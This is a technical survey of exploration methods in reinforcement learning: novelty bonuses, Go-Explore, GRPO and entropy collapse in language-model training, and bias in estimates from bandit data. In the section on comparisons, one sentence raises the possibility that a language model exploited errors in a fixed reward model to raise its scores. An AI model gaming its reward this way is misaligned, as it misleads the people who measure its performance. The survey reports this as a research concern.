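The methods above keep a separate record for each state, which is useless when each state is a camera image that never occurs twice. The learner then has to generalise from similar images, which doesn't necessarily make exploration easier. Foster and colleagues show that even if the highest achievable future reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the worst-case regret can grow exponentially with d.

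Most methods for neural networks therefore have no comparable guarantee. The usual approach adds an artificial reward for exploration, so that the learner maximises

r = rᵉ + β · rⁱ,

where rᵉ is the real reward, rⁱ is the *bonus* and β sets its weight. The learner adds up future bonuses in the same way as future rewards, so a bonus 20 steps away can draw it along the chain.

**Pseudo-counts.** In a small environment, the simplest bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits to a state. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, extended this to images. A model assigns an image the probability ρ before training on it and ρ′ afterwards. The pseudo-count is the number of visits that would explain this change if the model were simply counting,

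n̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If observing a state once more raises its estimated probability from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is 0.98 and the bonus is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99 and the bonus is about 0.1.

The count depends on what the model treats as similar. A clock in the corner of the screen can make every image look new, and a model that ignores small details may miss the key that opens the next door. Osband and colleagues say in the 2017 paper that such bonuses work well only if the model's way of generalising suits the task.

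Curiosity methods train a network to predict the next observation and use its error as an exploration bonus. This draws the learner towards things it doesn't yet understand, but also towards things that nobody could predict. Suppose a television pixel is black or white (0 or 1) with equal probability. The best forecast is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time. In a new corridor, the error might start at 1 and halve with each visit, so the total bonus never exceeds 2. The television's total reaches 2 after eight looks and grows by 0.25 with every further look. Researchers call this attraction to random noise the *noisy-TV problem*.

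In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) reduced the problem of learners earning a bonus for watching unpredictable things by predicting only the image features that help identify which action the learner took. The learner then earns no bonus for watching leaves move in the wind. But it still earns one for switching channels on a television, because its actions affect what is on the screen.

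Another remedy, used in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), is to reward *learning progress*, meaning the fall in prediction error. Once the network has learned to predict 0.5 for the random pixel, its error stays at 0.25, so watching the pixel earns no further reward. But if the learner needs hundreds of tries before its predictions start to improve, it gets no bonus for the early ones and may stop trying.

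In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) feed each image into a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce its output. The second network's error, which serves as the exploration bonus, is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks with training. Because the target depends only on the current image and not on what comes next, a television with 30 fixed channels soon stops attracting the learner, even if the channels change at random. A screen of fresh static can still attract the learner, because each image is new.

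The bonus can also run out before the learner has finished exploring. Suppose the learner has explored the first half of each of two corridors, and the bonus there is almost gone. The unexplored halves would still give a bonus, but nothing now rewards the learner for walking back to them. If its policy has changed in the meantime, it may also have forgotten how to get there.

**Ensembles.** A fourth approach imitates posterior sampling. The learner trains several value networks, each on a different random sample of its data, and picks one to follow for a whole episode. The networks' estimates are similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. If each of ten networks has an independent, even chance of overestimating the value of the unopened chest, the probability that none of them does is about one in a thousand. But adding networks doesn't help if they all generalise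 in the same way. Networks with similar starting weights, for example, may all underestimate the chest's value, and then the learner won't seek it out whichever network it follows.

In the 2017 paper, Osband and colleagues create disagreement by adding random noise to the recorded rewards before fitting the value function. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts a single reward by about 1 but the average of 100 rewards by only about 0.1, so exploration fades as data accumulate. For small problems with a separate value for each state, they prove a Bayesian regret bound that grows as √(SAH³K), the same rate as for posterior sampling, though only for one particular kind of prior.

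### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) addressed the problem of forgotten routes in *Go-Explore*. The learner keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, with a way to get back to each. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then tries random actions. If it reaches a new situation, or finds a better route to an old one, it updates the archive. In a second phase, it trains a policy to reproduce the best routes under random disturbances.

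This makes the 20-step chain easy. If the learner always returns to the furthest step so far, each random action has an even chance of moving it forward, so it needs 40 attempts on average. Even if it returns to a random step from the archive each time, it needs only about 420.

The designer has to decide which situations count as the same. Go-Explore grouped them by shrinking each game image to a few coarse grey pixels. A grouping that is too coarse may not distinguish a room entered with a key from the same room entered without one, while a grouping that is too fine fills the archive with trivial variations. Returning is simple when a simulator can restore a saved state, but a physical robot has to travel back, and replaying recorded actions may fail if the environment is unpredictable. Ecoffet and colleagues later added a version that trains a policy to return.

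The best-known test of all these methods was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb ladders, cross gaps and avoid a skull to get the first points. These are rounded average scores from the period.

| Method | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, an early neural-network learner (2015) | 0 | epsilon-greedy, no bonus |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,400 | 100 million frames |
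| No bonus, from the 2018 tests | 2,500 | 2 billion frames, sticky actions |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,150 | 2 billion frames, sticky actions |
| Go-Explore (2019) | over 43,000 | restored saved states during exploration |
| Go-Explore with added game knowledge (2019) | over 650,000 | also used position, room, level and keys |
| Average human player | 4,750 | |

"Sticky actions" means the game sometimes repeats the player's last action, which stops a learner from succeeding with a memorised series of button presses. Only the two rows from 2018 fairly compare a bonus with no bonus, and there the bonus roughly tripled the score. The learner without a bonus still did much better than DQN, so much of the progress since 2015 came from more data and better training. Go-Explore's scores show how much it helps to restore saved states, an advantage the other methods in the table didn't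 have.

### New layouts and lasting bonuses

*Montezuma's Revenge* has the same rooms in every episode, which suits an archive or a lifelong count. Many newer tests generate a different layout for each episode. In these, a lifelong bonus fades as the learner gets used to the general look of the rooms, even though it has never seen the current maze. *Episodic* bonuses reset at the start of each episode, and *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) credits them with much of the success in such environments.

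One of these bonuses, E3B, describes each observation by a list of features φ and pays

φᵀC⁻¹φ,

where C is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the observations so far in the episode. If the features only indicate the learner's position, the bonus is 1/(λ + n), where n is the number of earlier visits in the same episode. With λ = 0.1, a first visit pays 10, a second 0.91 and a third 0.48. The same image can therefore pay very different amounts, depending on what happened earlier in the episode. A policy with no memory can't tell a first visit from a third, so the choice of bonus and the choice of memory affect each other.

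An episodic bonus never fades, so it can change the learner's final behavior. Suppose a learner can reach a goal worth 1 in five steps, or in 20 by a longer route, with a new room at every step and a discount factor of 0.99. If each new room gives a bonus of more than about 0.01, the longer route has the higher return, and the learner will take it in every episode as long as the bonus remains in place.

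*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* notes that neither E3B nor NovelD, another episodic bonus, is a *potential-based* reward. Potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged because the sum of the bonuses along a route depends only on its start and end. Bonuses without this property can change which policy is best. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns similarly about any bonus that persists after the learner knows the environment well. Reducing β over time is a common remedy. The learner can also collect data with the bonus and train a separate policy on the real reward alone.

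*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines whether bonuses reward the right thing, using a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the learner makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a colourful display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display. The display responds to buttons and shows random colours according to a rule the learner already knows. The learner can hear the alarm either way, so playing teaches it nothing that it couldn't have learned after inspecting.

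They prove that the best policy under several common bonuses is to play. This holds for a count-based bonus when the horizon is at least 64 steps, for a surprise-based bonus at any discount factor, and for *empowerment*, which rewards the learner for being able to influence what it will observe. In a separate example, a bonus for visiting many different states leads the learner to an uninformative random state, where it stays.

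Rewarding changes in the learner's beliefs avoids the attraction to noise, but the way change is measured matters. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. If the learner finds out the truth at once, its two probabilities change by 1/2 each, for a total of 1. If it first gets a clue that moves the probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4, and then the full answer, the expected total change is 1.25, although it has learned the same thing. A bonus for the size of each change would therefore reward the learner for taking the clue first, even if this wasted time. Information gain, measured by entropy, adds up to one bit in both cases. Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted total of information gain always rewards strictly better exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds and the learner gives each a positive prior probability.

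These proofs concern learners that perfectly maximise the bonus and have no other reward. A real learner with a small, shrinking bonus may never reach the behaviour they describe, so the results don't imply that count-based bonuses are useless in practice. They are a reason to check what a learner with a high bonus is observing. If the bonus stays high while the number of distinct places visited stops growing, noise is the likely cause. If the bonus falls to almost nothing while large parts of the environment remain unvisited, the learner can probably no longer return to the frontier.

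### Choosing a method

Where failure is harmless, a quick first test is to run 1,000 episodes with random actions. If 1% of them reach a reward, the learner will have about ten successes to learn from, and epsilon-greedy is probably good enough. If none do, the success rate is most likely below 0.3% and could be as low as one in a million, so the learner needs some form of deep exploration.

If a simulator can save and restore states, the obvious choice is to return to promising states before exploring, then train with random disturbances so that the final policy doesn't depend on exact repetition. Otherwise, posterior sampling is a good default for problems small enough to list the states, and ensembles are the closest approximation to it for larger ones. A novelty bonus is worth adding when rewards are very rare and the environment contains little random noise. A lifelong bonus suits a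 fixed environment, while an episodic one suits layouts that keep changing.

How much computation is worthwhile also depends on how scarce data are. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* that computing power is usually the bottleneck in simulators, while data are often the bottleneck in real environments. A robot that can attempt only 50 episodes a day justifies far more computation per decision than a game that can be run in thousands of copies at once.

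Avoiding irreversible mistakes takes priority over all of these considerations. A learner that could injure someone or destroy its equipment should do its risky exploration in a simulator. In the real environment, it should take only actions it can recover from, even when it has strong reason to think that other actions would lead to a larger reward. This limit still applies after training in a simulator, because the simulator can be wrong about the rare events that cause permanent damage.

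## Exploring when the learner is a language model

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it works on a mathematics problem, its state is the problem and everything it has written so far, its action is the next token, and its only reward may come after thousands of tokens. Choosing tokens at random would not work, because there are about 150,000 options at each step. But earlier training on a large body of text has made sensible continuations more likely, so some of the model's attempts succeed.

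### Learning from a group of scored answers

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. A widely used algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), repeats three steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to one problem from the model.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if the program accepts it and 0 otherwise.
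3. Raise the probability of answers that scored above the group's average, and lower the probability of the rest.

The size of each change depends on the answer's *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

The learner moves the model's parameters in the direction Σ Aᵢ ∇ln π(yᵢ), where π(yᵢ) is the probability of answer yᵢ and Aᵢ is its advantage. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If half are correct, each correct answer's advantage is 1 and each wrong answer's is −1.

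If all the answers get the same reward, the rewards contain no information about which answers are better. Every advantage is zero, and the model doesn't change. Using the raw rewards instead wouldn't help. If every answer earned 1, the expected update would be Σ π(y)∇ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains both successes and failures with probability

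1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With 16 answers per group, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gives a signal in about 15% of groups. At a 0.1% success rate, only 1.6% of groups give a signal, and the model would need 693 answers for an even chance of at least one success. Very easy problems also waste answers, since a problem solved 99% of the time gives a signal in only about 15% of groups.

Discarding groups with equal rewards saves computation but leaves the hardest problems unsolved. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead samples a second, larger group at a higher *temperature* when every first attempt fails. At temperature t, a token with original probability p is sampled with probability proportional to p^(1/t). Suppose a solution depends on picking a token with probability 1% over one with 99%. A temperature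 of 1.5 raises the 1% to 4.5%, and the chance that at least one of 16 answers picks it rises from 15% to 52%. The higher temperature also makes mistakes elsewhere in the answer more likely, which is a good reason to use it only on problems the model can't otherwise solve. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the method averaged 53.6% accuracy over seven tests, compared with 50.3% for GRPO.

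### Why the answers become alike

As training proceeds, the model's answers to a problem tend to become nearly identical. *Policy entropy*, here the average entropy of the model's choice of next token, measures this. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a GRPO run in which policy entropy started at about 0.25, the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7%. It dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero. Researchers call this drop *entropy collapse*.

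Low entropy can be harmless, since a good bandit learner also ends up playing the best arm nearly all the time. It does harm if it comes before the model has found good solutions, or if users want several different attempts. Nearly identical answers also tend to get the same reward, so the learner has less to learn from as entropy falls.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted performance R to entropy H with the formula R = −a·e^H + b. If the formula holds, performance can't rise above b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. They also explain the fall in entropy with an approximation for small updates of size η,

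change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(ln π(token), A(token)),

where the covariance is over tokens that the model might choose next. Entropy falls when the more likely tokens also have higher advantages. Suppose the model picks one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is 0.198, so a step of η = 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02. If the rarer token is the better one and the signs are reversed, entropy rises by about as much.

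The approximation works well in practice. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared it with the measured change across 44 pairs of successive saved models. The approximation got the direction of the change right for 42 pairs, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, work out which tokens cause the drop in entropy. Making a common token more likely lowers entropy, and making a rare one more likely raises it. GRPO reinforces all the tokens in a correct answer equally, and most of them are common because the model wrote the answer itself, so correct answers tend to lower entropy. Wrong answers tend to raise it, because training makes their common tokens less likely. Luo and colleagues prove that the two effects would cancel on average if an answer's advantage were independent of its tokens. But they don't cancel completely.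 Li, Wang and colleagues report in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) that a model in training consistently assigned higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

The remaining imbalance can be tiny. Xu and colleagues propose a method, OPEFO, that estimates each token's effect on entropy, multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, and picks λ so that the two sides cancel. They call the imbalance under GRPO severe, but λ averaged about 0.001 over their training run, so the two sides differed by roughly 0.2%. This fits Luo and colleagues' prediction that a slight change in the weights is enough to turn falling entropy into rising entropy.

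Maximising reward also favours a single answer. Li and Li (2026) trained a policy on a 50-armed bandit with three groups of good arms in *LAD*, and GRPO settled on one arm. Their alternative aims for probabilities proportional to π_old · e^(A/η), where π_old is the old policy, A is an arm's advantage, and η here sets how strongly the policy favours better arms. With η = 1 and a uniform old policy, two arms with advantages of 1 and 0.9 would split the choices between them 52% to 48%, whereas pure maximisation would always play the first. The policy trained this way kept choosing arms from all three groups. In mathematics tests, the method averaged 40.1%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO.

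### Changing which updates count

GRPO usually makes several updates with each batch of answers, although the batch is slightly out of date after the first. To limit the effect, the learner *clips* the updates. Once a token in a correct answer has become 20% more likely than when the model sampled it, the learner stops reinforcing that token with that batch. This limit slows rare tokens more than common ones. One batch can raise a token's probability from 80% to 96%, but only from 1% to 1.2%, so a token that starts at 1% takes about 22 batches to reach 50%. *Clip-higher* raises the upper limit to 28%, which reduces this to 16 batches.

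The lower limit stops tokens in wrong answers from becoming too unlikely. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this limit raises entropy, while the upper limit lowers it. A designer can therefore preserve entropy by loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one. But Luo and colleagues point out that clip-higher has almost no effect if the learner makes only one update per batch, because the probabilities haven't changed yet.

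Cui and colleagues target the tokens with the highest covariance. Their *Clip-Cov* method ignores the updates from a few of these tokens, and their *KL-Cov* method penalises changes to the tokens' probabilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, gives a Clip-Cov setting of 0.0002, or about 150 tokens in a batch of 256 answers with 3,000 tokens each. In *Recipe*, a guide to using both methods with the training library verl, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with clip-higher, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov.

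Xu and colleagues compared most of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests and pass@64 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Pass@64 is the probability that at least one of 64 answers is correct.

| Method | Average accuracy | Pass@64, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 65.6 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 66.5 |
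| Entropy bonus | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Clip-higher | 49.8 | 63.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 64.7 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 65.5 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 68.4 |

Making one update per batch accounts for most of the improvement, although entropy still collapses. These runs also used a higher learning rate. Clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov raised average accuracy over ordinary GRPO but not pass@64, the measure that more varied answers should improve most. A single problem changes pass@64 by 3.3 points, so small differences in it mean little. Xu and colleagues also chose each method's best saved model by its score on the same tests, which somewhat inflates all the accuracy figures.

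### Rewarding randomness directly

An older remedy from reinforcement learning adds a bonus of α times the entropy to the reward. With a language model, this can spread probability over useless tokens. Moving a small amount of probability from a token with probability q to one with probability p raises entropy by ln(q/p) per unit moved. If q is 0.9, the gain is 2.2 for a plausible alternative with probability 0.1 but 20.6 for a nonsensical one with probability 10⁻⁹. If 100,000 such nonsensical tokens each have probability 10⁻⁹, the model picks one of them once in 10,000 steps on average. A response of 8,192 tokens then has a 44% chance of avoiding them all, compared with 95% for a response of 512 tokens.

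This calculation assumes that one bad token ruins the answer, which is too pessimistic if the model can notice and correct mistakes. Still, in tests by Huang, Lu and colleagues (*TRE*, 2026), a small entropy bonus helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried did harm when the limit was 4,096 tokens or more. Even with the 512-token limit, a bonus with α = 0.01 lowered accuracy on a number puzzle from 64.1% to about zero.

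The paper proposes *trust-region entropy*, which rewards randomness only among plausible tokens, such as the smallest set with a combined probability of 99%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on the number puzzle was 67.0%, compared with 64.1% without a bonus, 63.2% with an ordinary entropy bonus and 66.5% with KL-Cov. On mathematics, it beat KL-Cov by only 0.05 points. The method can't help the model find a good token it considers very unlikely, because that token falls outside the set.

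The right amount of entropy may also change during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a bonus that adjusts itself to keep the model's entropy above its level before training. Li and colleagues instead control which answers the learner uses. They drop answers with positive advantages when entropy is below the target range, and answers with negative advantages when it is above. With a constant target of 0.5, training became unstable after 200,000 samples. They attribute this to a shortage of wrong answers, since a model that is nearly always right produces few samples that raise entropy.

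The best results came from lowering the target steadily, from a range of 0.6–0.7 to one of 0.1–0.2. After 400,000 samples, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 16.2%, compared with 15.0% for Clip-Cov, 13.6% for clip-higher and 9.4% for GRPO. The claim that pass@32 rises by 50% is harder to accept, because the main comparison shows 46.7% against 40.0%, or 14 of 30 problems instead of 12.

### Rewarding new answers

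A novelty bonus can give the learner a signal even when every answer in a group is wrong. In 2025, Song, Kempe and Munos proposed a bonus that resembles an upper confidence bound and favours final answers that have rarely appeared.

GRPO can turn a small bonus of this kind into a large advantage. Suppose the learner gives 16 answers, all wrong. Fifteen are "12", which has appeared 900 times before, and one is "35", which has appeared four times. A bonus of 0.1/√n is 0.003 for "12" and 0.05 for "35". If the learner adds the bonus before calculating advantages, "35" gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as a single correct answer would get. Shrinking the bonus doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks with it. The designer can avoid this by adding the bonus after the division.

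Counting final answers also doesn't distinguish between methods that reach the same answer, and it hardly works for essays or long programs, which are almost never identical. Tuyls and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a novelty bonus from the model's internal representation of an answer. They found that training with this bonus reduced the number of attempts needed to solve competition problems, compared with GRPO. Such a bonus can reward a new method, but it may also reward a familiar method in new wording.

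### New solutions or more reliable old ones

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of answering any problem correctly on each sample, while another has a 90% chance on 60% of problems and no chance on the rest. At k = 1, the first model scores 5% and the second 54%. The first model has the higher pass@k from k = 18 onward, and at k = 64 it scores 96% to the second model's 60%.

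Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the original was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model better at producing solutions it could already find, adds no new ones, and often reduces the number of problems it can solve at all.

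Lucky guesses could explain such a result, since a model with many attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in one school mathematics set. The original model gave at least one correctly reasoned answer to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The researchers also found similar curves for programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works.

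But failing to sample a solution doesn't show that a model can't produce it, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. A solution with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear in 1,024 attempts. If training raised that probability to 50%, it would be odd to say that the model had learned nothing new.

Reinforcement learning can produce such jumps even though it reinforces only what the model samples. Suppose a problem requires five skills, and the model applies each correctly 5% of the time. It solves the problem in about three of every ten million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each skill to 80%, the model solves the hard problem 33% of the time without having seen a solution to it during training.

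Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training can have this effect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles the original had failed on every attempt, but improved less on tasks the original already did well. Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models to combine pairs of artificial text-editing functions and found that the models could then combine longer series of functions.

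Yu and colleagues' results are mixed. On a set of school competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@64 of 94.8% before training and between 89.6% and 94.8% after training with the five methods that have a reported score. Four of six methods raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score slightly from its original 92.8%. The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion for fairly short training on familiar kinds of problems. It gives little reason to think that reinforcement learning can never find new solutions, especially with longer training, more varied tasks or larger models. Yue and colleagues found that a model can also gain new solutions by learning from a stronger model's answers.

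### Which kind of uncertainty is lost

A fall in entropy can mean that the model makes fewer errors or that it has forgotten some ways of solving a problem. Yu and colleagues separate these cases. Let p be the probability of a correct answer. The entropy of the whole answer is

H = H(correct or not) + p · H(answer, if correct) + (1 − p) · H(answer, if wrong).

Total entropy can't distinguish a model that has stopped making errors from one that still makes them but has stopped using most of its correct methods. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, using four methods equally often, and otherwise makes one of 16 equally likely errors. Its entropy is 3.00. If training removes all the errors and keeps the four methods equally likely, entropy falls to 1.39. It also falls to 1.39 if the model succeeds 71.5% of the time, always by the same method, and divides its failures equally among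 the 16 errors.

Yu and colleagues grouped correct answers by main strategy to measure their variety. The effective number of strategies is e raised to the entropy of the groups' shares. Four equally common strategies count as 4, but if one accounts for 85% of the answers and the others for 5% each, they count as 1.8.

Across six training methods and two model sizes, every model with a reported result lost some variety in training, keeping between 84% and 99.9% of the original model's effective number of strategies. Models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but accuracy didn't consistently follow total entropy. The GTPO method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of the competition problems with a single answer. Wrong answers generally had higher entropy than correct ones, so high total entropy may largely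 reflect uncertainty among wrong answers.

These results come from one run per method and one family of models, and another model judged whether the reasoning was valid. They are still a good reason to record entropy separately for correct and wrong answers, along with answer length and the share of groups with mixed rewards. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% accuracy to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and most updates contained no differences in reward that could help it recover.

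### Exploring with comparisons

For tasks without a checkable answer, designers often ask people which of two responses they prefer. The usual model says that y beats y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))),

where r is a hidden reward. The learner looks for a policy with a high reward that stays close to a reference model π_ref, with a parameter β setting the penalty for moving away. If it simply compares its own samples, it may never discover a better but unusual response. A response with a probability of one in 10,000 appears once in 5,000 pairs on average.

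Xie and colleagues proposed an optimistic remedy in 2024, *exploratory preference optimisation*. If π is the best policy for a reward r, and V is the highest reward it can achieve after the penalty, then for any response y,

V − r(y) = −β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Lowering the probability of a familiar response is therefore the same as assuming that the best policy improves on it by a larger margin. The method adds a term to the usual training objective that lowers this probability. The learner then tries other responses more often, and people's comparisons show whether the optimism was justified.

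How much a comparison reveals also depends on which responses are compared. Suppose a weak response has a reward of 0, a good one 5 and an excellent one 6. The good response beats the weak one 99.3% of the time and the excellent one beats it 99.8% of the time, so comparisons with the weak response hardly separate the two. In a direct comparison, the excellent response beats the good one 73% of the time, and each such comparison gives roughly 50 times as much evidence. Under earlier guarantees, the number of comparisons needed could grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that a method that explores according to preferences can avoid this exponential growth.

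Optimism is riskier when a fixed reward model replaces people, because no new judgements correct the reward model's errors. In Huang and colleagues' tests, trust-region entropy raised the average score given by such a model from 3.24 to 3.88. The reward model's scores on its training data only went up to about 4.0. The responses may have improved that much, or the language model may have learned to exploit errors in the scoring. Huang and colleagues treat the score as correct and don't test for such exploitation.

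### Bandits in a prompt

A language model can also explore without any change to its parameters. The experimenter describes several arms in the prompt, lists the results so far and asks which arm to play next. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that most models they tested explored poorly. In many runs, the model abandoned the best arm after a few bad results, much like the greedy news site. GPT-4 did well in one setup, where it received a summary of each arm's results and reasoned step by step.

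Schmied and colleagues (2025) found similar greediness in Google's Gemma 2 models. The models could often describe a sensible exploration rule and calculate its values, but then played a different arm from the one the rule favored. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning made them explore more, though their exploration still fell short of what was possible. Nie and colleagues improved exploration by giving models the numbers that an upper confidence bound rule uses, or by training them on that rule's choices. These tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so they aren't good evidence about current ones.

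A newer model's exploration is easy to test. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and the model sees one result from each before choosing. A greedy learner never plays the better arm again in at least 16% of runs, because the better arm fails and the worse arm pays with probability 0.4 × 0.4. If the model abandons the better arm about as often, it isn't exploring enough. The experimenter should shuffle the arms' names and positions between runs, because a model that favours the first option could otherwise appear to explore well.

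It may be better to give the model only the part of the task that needs its knowledge. Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that language models were useful for suggesting promising candidates when there were too many possible actions to try. For example, a company could ask a model for 20 headlines, then use Thompson sampling to decide which one each visitor sees.

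## Estimating from data that the learner selected

An organisation that has run a bandit algorithm often wants to use the data for more than choosing an arm. A news site may want to know each article's click rate, or how many clicks a different policy would have received. The obvious estimate of an arm's mean reward, the average of its observed rewards, tends to be too low if the learner used early results to decide how often to play the arm.

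### Why averages come out too low

Suppose a learner tosses two fair coins, A and B, once each. If only one lands heads, the learner tosses that coin again. If both land the same way, it picks one at random to toss again. The four possible outcomes of the first two tosses are equally likely.

| First toss of A | First toss of B | Next toss | Expected final average of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | A or B at random | 0.875 |
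| heads | tails | A | 0.75 |
| tails | heads | B | 0 |
| tails | tails | A or B at random | 0.125 |

The expected average of A is therefore 0.4375, not 0.5, and the same is true of B. As on the greedy news site, further results tend to correct a lucky start but not an unlucky one. Nie and colleagues showed in 2018 that many bandit algorithms produce this downward bias.

The size of the bias follows from a simple identity. Let N be the number of times the learner plays an arm with mean reward μ. Each play has an expected reward of μ whatever happened before, so the expected total reward is μ·E[N]. It follows that

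E[average] − μ = −Cov(N, average) / E[N].

For coin A, the covariance is 0.09375 and the expected number of tosses is 1.5, so the bias is −0.0625. There is no bias if N doesn't depend on the results. The identity also shows how a company can avoid the bias when it repeats an experiment many times: it can divide the total reward across runs by the total number of plays.

These figures apply to a coin chosen in advance. The coin that looks better at the end has an expected average of 0.6875, which is too high. Picking a winner usually causes this error, which would also occur if each coin were tossed twice.

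*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) finds the downward bias in a much larger trial with two equally good arms. In the first half, the learner picks each arm with probability 1/2. In the second half, it picks the arm with the higher first-half average 90% of the time. First-half results make up about 36% of the final average for the arm that was ahead at halfway, but about 83% for the arm that was behind. Later results therefore dilute a lucky first half much more than an unlucky one.

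### How slowly the bias shrinks

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out the bias for UCB1 and similar rules, which play the arm with the highest value of its average plus f_t/√n. Here n is the number of plays so far and f_t sets the size of the bonus, with f_t = √(2 ln t) for UCB1. They measure the error of an arm's average by the *Z-statistic*,

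Z = √N · (average − μ) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. This is the error in units of the *standard error*, σ/√N. With a fixed number of plays, Z is zero on average. Under these rules, its expected value after T rounds is approximately

- −σ/f_T for an arm that is worse than the best,
- −(1 − 1/m) · σ/f_T for each of m arms that tie for best.

With UCB1, the bias, measured in standard errors, therefore shrinks only as 1/√(ln T). For two tied arms with σ = 0.99 (the proof for UCB1 requires σ < 1), the formula gives −0.133 after 1,000 rounds and −0.094 after a million, so a thousand times as much data removes less than a third of this bias.

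Bias barely affects the estimate for a single best arm, because that arm gets nearly all the plays whatever its early results. For a clearly worse arm, the bias in units of reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Wang and colleagues consider the small number of plays a bigger problem for such an arm than the bias.

More exploration reduces the bias but raises regret. The bias is proportional to 1/f_T, while regret is roughly f_T² times the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms, where Δ is the gap between an arm's mean reward and the best arm's. Suppose two arms succeed with probability 0.6 and a third with probability 0.5. After a million rounds of UCB1, the formulas give a bias of −0.047 standard errors for each of the better arms and a regret of about 276. Doubling the bonus would halve the bias to −0.023 and quadruple the regret to about 1,105.

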